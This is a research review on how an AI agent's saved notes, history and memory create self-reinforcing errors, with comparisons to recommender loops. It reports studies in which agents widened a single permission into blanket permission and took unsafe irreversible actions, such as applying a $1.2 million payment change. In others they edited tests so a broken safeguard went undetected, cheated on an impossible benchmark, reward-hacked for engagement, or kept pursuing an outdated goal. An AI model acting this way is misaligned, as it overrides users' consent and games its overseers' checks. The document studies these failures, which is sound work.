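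In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. The newer models all kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from brief fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally increased the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, seemed to recognize the right goal but didn't fully return to it.

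Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash seem to behave like the urn model under the majority rule, with one stable state where the history is clean and another where it is bad. The history stays in whichever state it starts in, so a test that starts from a clean history would miss the danger. GPT-5.1 seems to have only the clean state. The evidence is thin, because every takeover in this test continued the same run by GPT-4o mini. To locate a tipping point, Menon and colleagues would need histories with low, moderate and high drift.

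The researchers also tested whether a model's own history could keep it pursuing an outdated goal. An agent pursued profits for 15 steps, then they edited its original instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The agents received no message announcing the change, so those that didn't switch may have missed it or given more weight to 15 steps of consistent history than to a single edited line.

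In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most of the newer models recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o mini. One explanation Menon and colleagues suggest is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Mistakes also last longer in the fund, because a bad investment stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it, while patients leave the queue as doctors see them. In some of the fund experiments, agents correctly invested each quarter's new money but never sold the unsuitable stocks they already held.

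## How notes an agent writes affect its later work

The notes an agent saves can carry a mistake into one session after another. The agent finishes a task and writes down a lesson. In a later session, it retrieves the lesson, acts on it, and writes another lesson based on the result.

Retrieved notes strongly influence an agent's later work because agents tend to imitate them. Xiong and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. If a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output will probably resemble the stored output, including any mistakes.

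Suppose a coding agent reruns a failed test and it passes. The agent writes a note that the test is unreliable and that a rerun fixes it, although the real cause is an intermittent bug. A week later the test fails again. The agent reads its note, reruns the test until it passes, and adds that the advice worked. Two successful reruns now seem to support the note, but the bug is still there. Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap, in which a stored lesson reinforces the error that produced it.

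They propose verifying each lesson after the agent draws it from experience. The check has to be independent to be much use. A second copy of the model that read only the notes would see two successes and probably approve the lesson. A reviewer who ran the test a hundred times or read the code might find the bug.

### Broad notes from narrow requests

A note can also do harm when nothing went wrong in the session that produced it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models and GPT-5.6 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that there was no need to check. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

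The researchers loaded each note into a fresh session with a much more serious simulated task. A judge model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In 200 of these tasks, looking at the details would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, an optional check would reveal the problem. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking. The instructions always told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

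Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 took them 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one task, the user asked for new payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without a note, but it applied the settings in all ten runs with a note it had written after deleting some test results.

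Some newer models were much less susceptible. On the 200 tasks that called for asking the user a question, notes raised the rate from about 1% to 16% for Opus 4.8 and from about 1% to 5% for Fable 5.

An agent can broaden a permission when it writes the note or when it acts on it. In the payment example, the user had said "no need to check with me" about one deletion, but the note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." An agent that follows such a note literally will act without asking even when it should ask. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the original instructions on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible ones. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

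To isolate the second route, the researchers replaced the note with a transcript of the original session. A transcript can't broaden what the user said, but using one still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes usually led to more unsafe actions than transcripts did, so both routes matter.

Better wording may therefore help less than one would expect. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Only Sonnet 4.6 had rates that high, so these figures are probably for that model. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its unsafe actions increased too. Liang and colleagues suggest training agents to record who gave a permission and for what task, and having the surrounding software ask the user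 again before the agent does something irreversible based on a remembered preference. The second idea looks more promising because it would work even if the agent misread its note, but they tested neither.

Notes can bias an agent's judgment in opposite directions. Some scripted users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from those sessions, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other users complained that soft feedback had let their errors through. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

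### Repeated sessions without a closed loop

These experiments follow a note from one session to one later task. In an experiment on software tests, Liang and colleagues also varied the number of earlier sessions. In those sessions, the code was correct and its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. The agent kept its own note throughout. The researchers then used 50 new cases in which the test was correct, a safeguard in the code was broken, and the agent couldn't edit the code. One faulty permission check, for example, gave an unknown user administrator rights. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the problem. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

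| Model | No notes | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 52 | 79 | 78 | 99 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | 54 | 81 | 82 | 80 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 11 | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 41 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

More practice sometimes made things worse, but not steadily. Most of Sonnet 5's increase came from a single session, and it leveled off by the fifth. Each figure with notes comes from only six series of sessions, so the rise and fall for Opus 4.8 may be due to chance.

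Even a steady rise would not have been evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, because every practice session influenced the agent in the same way, by adding another legitimate repair. The agent could not write notes during the tasks with broken safeguards, so what it did to those safeguards never entered its notes. Testing for a loop would require letting the agent write a note after it had hidden a defect, then checking whether the note made it more likely to hide the next one.

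The notes also affected results on ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. After ten practice sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, up from 29%. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hardly changed, going from 18% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached a limit of 300 messages as honest, which complicates the Fable 5 result. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% without notes to 34% with them. Together with its overall cheating rate, which barely changed, these figures imply that about 82% of its runs without notes finished, but only about 56% of those with notes did. So honest runs that finished became rarer. The notes may have led Fable 5 to keep working on an impossible task until it ran out of messages.

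Liang and colleagues designed all these tasks to fall outside the situations where the notes applied. The results show that harmless sessions can produce harmful notes, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, where many later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

### A store that never deletes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran an agent for 150 steps, feeding its answers back into its memory. Each memory store covered one fact about an invented company, such as its quarterly revenue, and began with ten records. In the main experiment, the researchers planted a figure that was wrong by one digit in nine of them. At each step, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. The store kept every record, and nobody warned the agent about errors.

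The researchers summarize each model's behavior in a copy function:

γ(φ) = the probability of a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved records is false

Averaging γ over the possible retrievals gives the function g(x) from the urn model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the measured values included these:

| False records among the eight retrieved | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
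| Chance of a false answer | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |

Two true records were usually enough for Gemma to answer correctly, but one was not. This makes the first few answers very important. At the start, the only true record is among the eight retrieved 80% of the time, so the chance of a false answer is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.93 ≈ 0.94

This is more than the store's false share of 0.90, so the false share tends to rise. But if the agent happens to answer correctly, the store then has two true records out of 11, and the agent will retrieve both about half the time. The chance of another false answer drops to about 0.51, well below the new false share of 0.82, so the false share tends to fall.

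The final results clustered toward the extremes. In 220 runs with five open-weight models, 173 stores ended up mostly false (95% on average), 39 ended up no more than 31% false, and only eight ended in between. The average over all runs was 79% false, but only 18 runs finished within 10 points of that.

### Early luck or the topic

Early luck probably isn't the whole explanation. In another test, Chen and colleagues started Gemma with only one false record out of ten, and 10 of 20 stores still ended up mostly false. If Gemma copied a lone false record only 3% of the time, this should almost never have happened. But the 3% comes from stores that began 90% false and then recovered, so it may describe only topics on which Gemma already tended to answer correctly.

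The topic (the invented company with its true and false figures) accounted for about 58% of the variation in where the 220 stores ended up, and the model for only 6%. Perhaps some topics lead to a false store almost regardless of the first answers. Such a store would not be sensitive to small deviations, unlike one that turns false because of a single unlucky answer. Running the same topic many times from the same start would show which kind it produces.

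### Predicting the direction

Chen and colleagues also derived a threshold for stores in which false records are still rare. If a small share x of the records is false, the agent retrieves a false one in about 8x of its steps. It copies that record with probability γ(1/8), so the chance of a new false record is about

8x × γ(1/8)

This exceeds x only if γ(1/8) is greater than 1/8, so an agent that copies a lone false record more than one time in eight will tend to spread it.

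The researchers tested this rule on real capital cities, with one false record out of ten at the start. It gave the correct direction, up or down, in 353 of 360 runs, but always guessing "down" would have been right in about 340, because only about 19 of the stores ended up mostly false. The copying rates came from the same runs whose direction they were used to predict, so the test was more a check that the theory is consistent than a forecast.

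The models' own knowledge of capital cities also helped them resist false records. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the false capital 41% of the time for the facts they knew best and 71% for those they knew least, compared with 100% for facts about invented companies. In runs that started with nine false records out of ten, about 17% of the stores on capitals ended up mostly false, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented companies. The danger is therefore greatest for information the agent can't get anywhere else, such as a customer's preferences or the reason for an earlier decision.

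Two more capable commercial models did no better on invented companies. The store ended up mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, or 85% overall. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than 50%. (A summary page in their paper gives 78.6% for these models, but that is the rate for the open-weight ones.) Both models are now old, and Fable 5's results in Liang and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to assume current models would behave the same way.

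### How the agent looks up its notes

The retrieval rule greatly affected the outcome. Many real agents retrieve the records most similar to the question rather than random ones. When Chen and colleagues used this method in a smaller test, stores that started with one false record out of ten ended up mostly false 3% of the time, compared with 53% under random retrieval. For stores that started with nine false records, the rate rose from roughly 90% to 100%.

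Similarity search can't favor the true figure here, because the question doesn't contain it. In a check before this test, the search returned the same eight records at every step. A fixed result like this cuts the return link, one of the four links, so new answers had little chance to influence later ones. Each store therefore tended to stay mostly correct or mostly false, whichever it was at the start. The threshold of one in eight applies only to random retrieval.

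### Correct early, and don't trust the majority

Chen and colleagues tested several ways to keep a store from becoming mostly false. In one experiment, they replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with the correct answers. Stores ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when these corrections came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without corrections.

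Adding 15 corrections at the start takes a store from 9 false records out of 10 to 9 out of 25, which lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 to a store that already holds 145 records makes little difference. Late corrections also could not influence later answers, because the run ended as soon as they were added.

Each of these percentages comes from only 15 runs, so they differ by only one to three runs. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a larger experiment with 220 runs each. With 45 corrections, the stores reached on average 59% of the highest possible false share when the corrections came first, 67% when they were evenly spaced, and 77% when they came last. A developer with limited time should therefore check an agent's first notes on a subject most carefully.

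A consistency check let a new answer into the store only if it matched the majority of the retrieved records. This helped when most records were true, but when most were false, the check rejected correct answers and admitted false ones. In a follow-up with three models, the stores ended up on average 73%, 75% and 93% false without the check, and about 99% false with it for all three models.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent, as the attempts in Cheng and colleagues' majority vote were. In a memory store, a hundred matching records may all come from one mistake. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest check, and some real systems also consider other signs of quality, so their result doesn't show that every filter fails. But a filter that relies on the store can't distinguish a well-supported fact from an error that the agent has repeated.

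The researchers also labeled each record with its source, which reduced false stores for only two of the five models. A label saying that the agent wrote a record doesn't indicate whether the record is true.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Agents also store general rules, and deleting a bad one may not get rid of it for good. Suppose the battery agent's developer deletes the note that recommends the trade newsletter but keeps the logs of earlier sessions. The logs show that each day the agent opened the newsletter first and finished its briefing. When the agent next looks through the logs for useful lessons, it may write the same recommendation again.

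In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction, in which a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent infers the same faulty rule from that record. They propose keeping the records but discarding the rules. Before each task, their system retrieves relevant records and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. It deletes the guidance afterwards and uses past results to decide which approach to take next time.

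The researchers tested memory designs with three language models on household tasks described in text, a simulated web shop, and simple science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the agents faced new tasks while their memories stayed fixed. The table averages the results over all nine combinations of model and task type.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
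| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better on average than none, despite the paper's title. But adding stored rules to the records usually made the agent perform worse. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that notes generally did more damage than transcripts, since a short rule can easily leave out the conditions that made it true.

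The last design also has the advantage of letting the agent choose how to use its records. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, in which both versions wrote guidance for the current task but only one saved it for later. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was saved. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates on the same tasks were 96.0% and 92.7%.

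These results are good evidence that saved rules can hurt performance, but weaker evidence that errors lead to more errors. A rule might do harm because the agent applies it to the wrong task, or because it takes up space that a more useful record could have filled. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules were associated with later faulty ones, but they don't claim the earlier rules caused the later ones. With both records and rules in memory, Llama 4 Scout's success rate declined in later rounds, especially on the science tasks. A loop in which errors lead to more errors could cause such a decline, but so could a growing number of irrelevant notes.

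Discarding rules also leaves part of the loop in place. If temporary guidance causes a mistake, the record of it stays in memory, and the agent may derive the same bad guidance from that record next time. An independent review of the records would still be useful, particularly for tasks that the agent wrongly recorded as successes.

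## Where recommender loops and agent loops match and differ

An agent that reruns a failing test because of a note it wrote earlier resembles a person whose feed is full of activists they once followed in a moment of anger. In both cases, something saved earlier affects what they see and do next. The similarity is closer for some of the four links than for others.

| Link | Video site and viewer | Agent and its notes | Similarity |
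|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A company's ranking model picks videos by predicted engagement | The agent and its software pick pages and notes for a task | Similar methods, different goals |
| Uptake | The videos compete with everything else in the viewer's life | The text may be all the agent has on the subject | Weak |
| Retention | Opinions fade, but subscriptions and logs last | Notes last until someone changes or deletes them | Strong for records, weak for memories |
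| Return | Clicks change the next list | Notes change what the agent reads next | Strong |

### Choosing the next input

The software that looks up an agent's notes can work much like a recommender. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Agent Memory as Recommendation*, treat the agent's current question as the user, its stored messages as the items, and the text that fits into its context as the list on the screen. In one test, a typical history held about 4,900 messages, and the model could read only 2,700 tokens of it. Their system picks 128 candidates with searches that take little compute, ranks them, and adds the highest-ranked first until the space is full. On questions that required evidence from several sessions, it beat the other memory methods by 11 to 33 percentage points.

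Zhang and Sun's ranker is meant to help the agent answer correctly. It learned from labels showing which messages contained the evidence for 152 practice questions, and then stayed fixed. A feed's ranker learns from reactions to lists its earlier versions produced, which is how Pinterest's engineers ended up with a model they couldn't improve. Zhang and Sun's system can't get stuck that way, because the agent's use of a note never changes the ranker. But they mention another memory system that keeps training its ranker on which notes the model cites, which would bring the problem back.

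Having a task protects an agent from self-reinforcing loops only if something checks the result. A note that calls the trade newsletter the best source on battery prices is relevant to every question about battery prices, even if the note is wrong, so a ranker that sorts by relevance will keep retrieving it.

A feed also involves two parties, a ranker that selects items and a viewer who can correct its mistakes by skipping dull ones. When the same model chooses the pages and then reads them, a tendency to overrate the newsletter affects both steps, and there is no separate viewer to correct it. Even so, the model doesn't control selection alone, because the surrounding software, called a harness, determines what goes into its context. Zhang and colleagues' paper on harnesses cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another. Those figures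 measure performance, not drift, but the harness could plausibly matter as much for drift.

### Scoring better by changing the audience

A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicted.

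They then tested when training leads a program to cause such a shift for higher reward. In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point on the next turn. A program trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced programs that didn't. The researchers then kept the reward the same but added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Programs that had cooperated were scoring well because of their earlier moves, so the outer loop tended to copy them, and cooperation often spread.

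Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing people an article always raises their interest in similar ones, and that people who like what they see come back more often. This built in a shift in users' interests, so the experiment tested only whether the outer loop would enlarge it. The outer loop made interests change faster and further, but only with recommenders that predicted more than about 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

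A deployed agent with fixed weights doesn't learn to make its own future inputs easier, but developers can still select for that behaviour when they choose between agents. Suppose the power company tries ten versions of the battery agent for a month and keeps the one that readers rate highest. The company may pick a version that has taught its readers to expect optimistic prices. It would then be acting as the outer loop, rewarding that behaviour without intending to.

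### What else the reader has to go on

A Facebook user whose feed changes still gets information from friends, television and other websites, but an agent asked about a customer's preferences may have only its notes to rely on. Its training provides general knowledge from outside those notes, but that doesn't help with facts about one customer.

Agents may also react to their own earlier states. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a simulated social network in which GPT-4o-mini played the users. When agents had a detailed memory and their earlier states were fed back to them, polarization ended at 2.99 on the study's index. It ended at 2.70 with the same memory but no feedback, and at 2.39 with a simpler memory and no feedback. With Qwen3.5-4B, the feedback changed the result by only 0.12, less than the margin given for either figure.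 The effect therefore seems to depend on the model, and in any case these agents could read only one another's posts and their own records.

### Memories and records

An agent's notes, like a list of followed accounts, keep their full influence until someone edits them, even if nobody remembers why the agent wrote them.

Forgetting can keep errors from becoming permanent. Chen and colleagues contrast their stores, which never deleted anything, with memories another team analyzed, in which new entries replace old ones. Errors come and go in that kind of memory, so the share of wrong entries has a long-run average instead of getting stuck near 0% or 100%. Human memory probably works more like the kind that replaces old entries.

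Developers can repair an agent's records, but nobody can restore a viewer's earlier opinions. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains that developers currently favour improving agents through memories, skills and tools because people can inspect such changes, limit where they apply and reverse them. Even Chen and colleagues' polluted stores still contained the correct figures. When the agent had eight tries at a question instead of one, its chance of giving the right answer at least once was 38 percentage points higher, though this helps only if someone can recognize the right answer.

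Copying also makes errors spread faster. A company can load one misleading note into 1,000 agents in a second, whereas a misleading video has to persuade its viewers one at a time.

### Inside one process or through the world

Chen and colleagues argue that the mathematics of recommender loops doesn't carry over to memory loops. A recommender's loop passes through the outside world, and the analysis depends on how the world responds. The same is true of predictive policing software, which sends police to places where they have already made arrests. In a memory loop, a single model reads records it wrote itself, with no environment and no second agent. Chen and colleagues keep only one lesson from the older research, which is to study the loop's fixed points instead of the quality of individual predictions.

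They are right about their own experiment, in which nothing changed except the store. Their argument is also a good reason not to apply numbers from recommender studies to agents. If a viewer's history stops affecting YouTube's sidebar after 30 videos, we can't infer from that how long an agent will keep following a note. But many agents also write code, edit documents and publish pages that they may read again later, so their loops also pass through the world outside the store.

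*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested such a loop with 15 coding agents. Each agent wrote a program and then extended it several times as new requirements arrived. It kept no notes or conversation from earlier steps, so its earlier work could influence it only through the code. "Erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions, rose over time in 77% of the agents' projects, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects. Telling GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but erosion still rose from step to step.

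That pattern is consistent with bad code leading to worse code, but programs also get messier because they have to do more. The human projects are an imperfect control, since one saved change in a mature project may be much smaller than the changes needed to meet a new set of requirements. To isolate the loop, Orlanski and colleagues would need to give some agents clean code halfway through and check whether erosion then rose more slowly than for the other agents.

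Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran a cleaner test, although they simulated the outside world. They gave a model a question and several real web pages, and had it answer ten times. Then they turned one answer into an online article, replaced one of the pages with it, and repeated the process. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, its ten answers named different people at first. After five rounds, all ten named the same people. One streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, and another who had often appeared at first was no longer in any.

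Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with three families of models, and 79.6% ended with essentially the same answer every time. In some simulations, new articles written by the model had to compete with the original pages in a search. Answers did not converge when Druck and Smith added no articles by the model, so the loop caused the loss of variety. The models also cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality, which strengthened the loop.

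The simulated web contained no new writing by anyone else. On the real web, other people's pages would keep pulling the mix back toward an outside value, like the coin in the partial-correction rule. How much they would help depends on how often search engines show them. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found that when AI had written 67% of the available pages, more than 80% of the pages their search displayed were AI-written. In the urn model, g(0.67) would then be above 0.8, so the AI-written share would keep rising if each displayed page led to another of the same kind. Yu and colleagues measured which pages the search displayed, but not whether those pages led to more like them. The accuracy of answers stayed stable, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the change.

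### Early luck and split outcomes

Early events mattered a great deal in Chen and colleagues' stores. Whether the false share had risen or fallen after only two of the 150 steps correctly predicted the outcome in 12 of their first 15 runs, and checking after 30 steps did no better. The size of the store doesn't fully explain this. One record changes the proportions of a small store more than those of a large one, but they calculate that either outcome was still arithmetically possible until step 49. They have no explanation for why the direction was settled so much earlier.

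Nine runs of the same question about Twitch also each ended with different surviving names, presumably because different articles happened to come first. YouTube's sidebar fits this pattern poorly because recent videos soon displace old ones. A list of followed accounts fits better. Whether early events matter most seems to depend more on whether the system discards old material than on whether the reader is a person or a model.

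Averages can mislead in both fields, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues' stores split, so almost none of them is close to the average. To check that the split came from the agent reading its store, they simulated a writer that ignored the store and wrote false answers 30% of the time. The simulated writer left 113 of 300 stores between 35% and 50% false, compared with 7 of 220 for the real models. Copying therefore pushed the stores apart, although the topic also strongly influenced which way each one went.

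Averages across YouTube users hide a small group who watch a lot of extremist videos. These people may have differed from other users before they first visited the site, and researchers can't observe how the same people would have behaved with a different feed. The agent experiments produce a similar distribution, but only they show that a loop helped create the split.

### Many viewers and many copies

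Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site with a feed for AI agents. Only agents can post in its thousands of themed forums. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which new forums an agent would join, using ten weeks of data that included almost 80,000 active agents. On average, a list of the ten most popular forums included 2.3% of an agent's later choices, compared with 1.5% for a standard method that learns each user's tastes. The taste-based methods did no better on agents with long histories.

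Li and colleagues also trained their systems on older data, leaving gaps of up to four weeks before the test. Such gaps usually make predictions about people worse, because interests change, but they made no clear difference with the agents. The agents therefore showed no sign of the gradual change in taste that a rabbit hole would require.

The data record where agents posted but not what they read, and many owners schedule their agents' activity. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents share a few underlying models and keep little memory between sessions, and that agents with richer memories might develop lasting preferences. If they are right, the typical Moltbook agent lacks the retention link.

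A site full of similar agents might still develop a loop through its popularity ranking. People with different tastes pull a ranking in different directions, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Their votes would look like broad agreement but contain little more information than one vote.

### Agents that seek approval

Some systems combine parts of both loops. *EchoTrace* (2026) examined a recommender built on a language model, with earlier recommendations from a language model inserted into users' histories. It used attention scores, which measure how much weight the model gives each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, the history item with the highest score was one of the inserted recommendations. This is a plausible way for a recommender to start basing new recommendations on its own earlier ones, though a high attention score doesn't prove that the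 item changed the next recommendation.

An agent can also have engagement as its task. In 2024, Pan and colleagues had agents repeatedly revise social media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. They called this in-context reward hacking. The model's weights stay fixed, but feedback in its context leads it to optimize a measurable goal and worsen outcomes that nobody measured. This loop combines a recommender's goal with an agent's mechanism, so developers choose whether the two kinds of system have different goals.

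Pan and colleagues' result remains a standard example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rising toxicity as agents exploiting a feedback loop. *COBALT* (2026) tested a related weakness by giving models faulty tests for their code. Even the latest models it tested often changed a correct program to fit a wrong test. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem without removing it.

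In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used feedback to change models' weights rather than their context. They had two small open-weight models write competing posts about news articles, let simulated readers choose between them, and trained each model on the winning posts and the readers' comments. After training, Qwen3-8B's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama 3.1 8B also won more often, but its share of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

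El and Zou ran similar contests for sales pitches and election messages. Competing for approval often made the models less honest. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, and the exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. El and Zou trained each model only once, so the experiment can't show whether the harm would keep growing over repeated rounds.

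### Lock-in between people and chatbots

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a loop in which a chatbot and its users learn from each other. People pick up beliefs from the chatbot, the developer trains the next version on what they write, and that version repeats those beliefs to all its users. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which a belief has become dominant and very hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

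Researchers call the echo chambers of recommender systems the closest analogy to agent loops, though they acknowledge that the evidence on echo chambers is mixed. A recommender adapts to each user and might drive groups apart. Developers mostly train chatbots on the combined preferences of all users, so a chatbot might instead pull everyone toward the same view.

Their model has one chatbot and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. Every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs, multiplying the confidence each person reports by λ₁. Each person then combines the chatbot's answer with their own measurements, multiplying the chatbot's confidence by λ₂. People mistakenly treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the chatbot earlier.

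A person's old evidence thus reaches the chatbot with weight λ₁, goes out to all N − 1 people with weight λ₂, and comes back in all of their reports. One round trip multiplies its weight by

gain = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the gain is below 1, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled evidence, and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate. Errors in the first few measurements then become permanent, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the true value. With 100 people, the gain exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1.

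Lock-in looks this easy because we are assuming that the chatbot trusts each person as much in a group of a million as in a group of ten. If it divided its trust equally, so that λ₁ was 1 / (N − 1), the gain would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. They also warn that a chatbot personalized for one user could lock in that user's beliefs. With only one user, though, the gain in their formula is λ₁ × λ₂, so lock-in would require at least one of the two to trust the other more than itself.

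They also simulated the loop in text, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano that started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarized the group's views and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether history will judge Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring earlier, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. But the instructions specified how much the agents should trust the expert, and language models generally conform more than people do.

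Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 840,000 conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, collected over a year from a website that offered access to both. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three switches to a new model version that they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

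Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety fell when users were switched to new versions. A new version could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. The data also don't show whether the new versions had learned from these users. The researchers suggest using a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen people, to test how the answers affect users. To test how users affect later models, a chatbot company would have to train versions of its model with and without messages from users whom earlier versions had influenced.

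## How to measure self-reinforcement in a long-running agent

A company can copy an agent together with everything it has saved and run the copies side by side, so most study designs from recommender research are easier to run on agents and give clearer results.

### Replaying the same tasks

Counterfactual bots share a history and then follow different rules, while the agent version keeps the tasks the same and varies the history. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes this as a standard of evidence for claims that something in an agent's history made it fail. Anyone making such a claim should restore the agent to a saved state, remove or replace the suspect part of the history, and run the agent again several times. They should also rerun it with the history unchanged, because a language model's answers may vary by chance.

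In this invented example, the battery agent gets 15% of its prices wrong after three months of use. Its developer saves the web pages needed for a set of old requests, so that every copy of the agent searches the same pages. The developer then runs three copies that start with different material.

| What the copy starts with | Wrong prices (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Its notes | 13% |
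| Its full history, including notes and old briefings | 15% |

The notes alone are enough to produce 8 of the 10 added percentage points, but the rest of the history could produce more than the remaining 2, because the old briefings may repeat the same wrong prices. A copy with the briefings but no notes might still get 12% wrong, in which case deleting the notes would remove only 3 points. The developer would have to run this fourth copy to find out.

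The developer would need about 140 independent prices per copy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 15%, and about 4,700 per copy to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 13% and 15%.

The effect of notes can also vary between tasks. Liang and colleagues compared notes with transcripts of the same sessions. On tasks involving a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. When the task was to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of which was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts.

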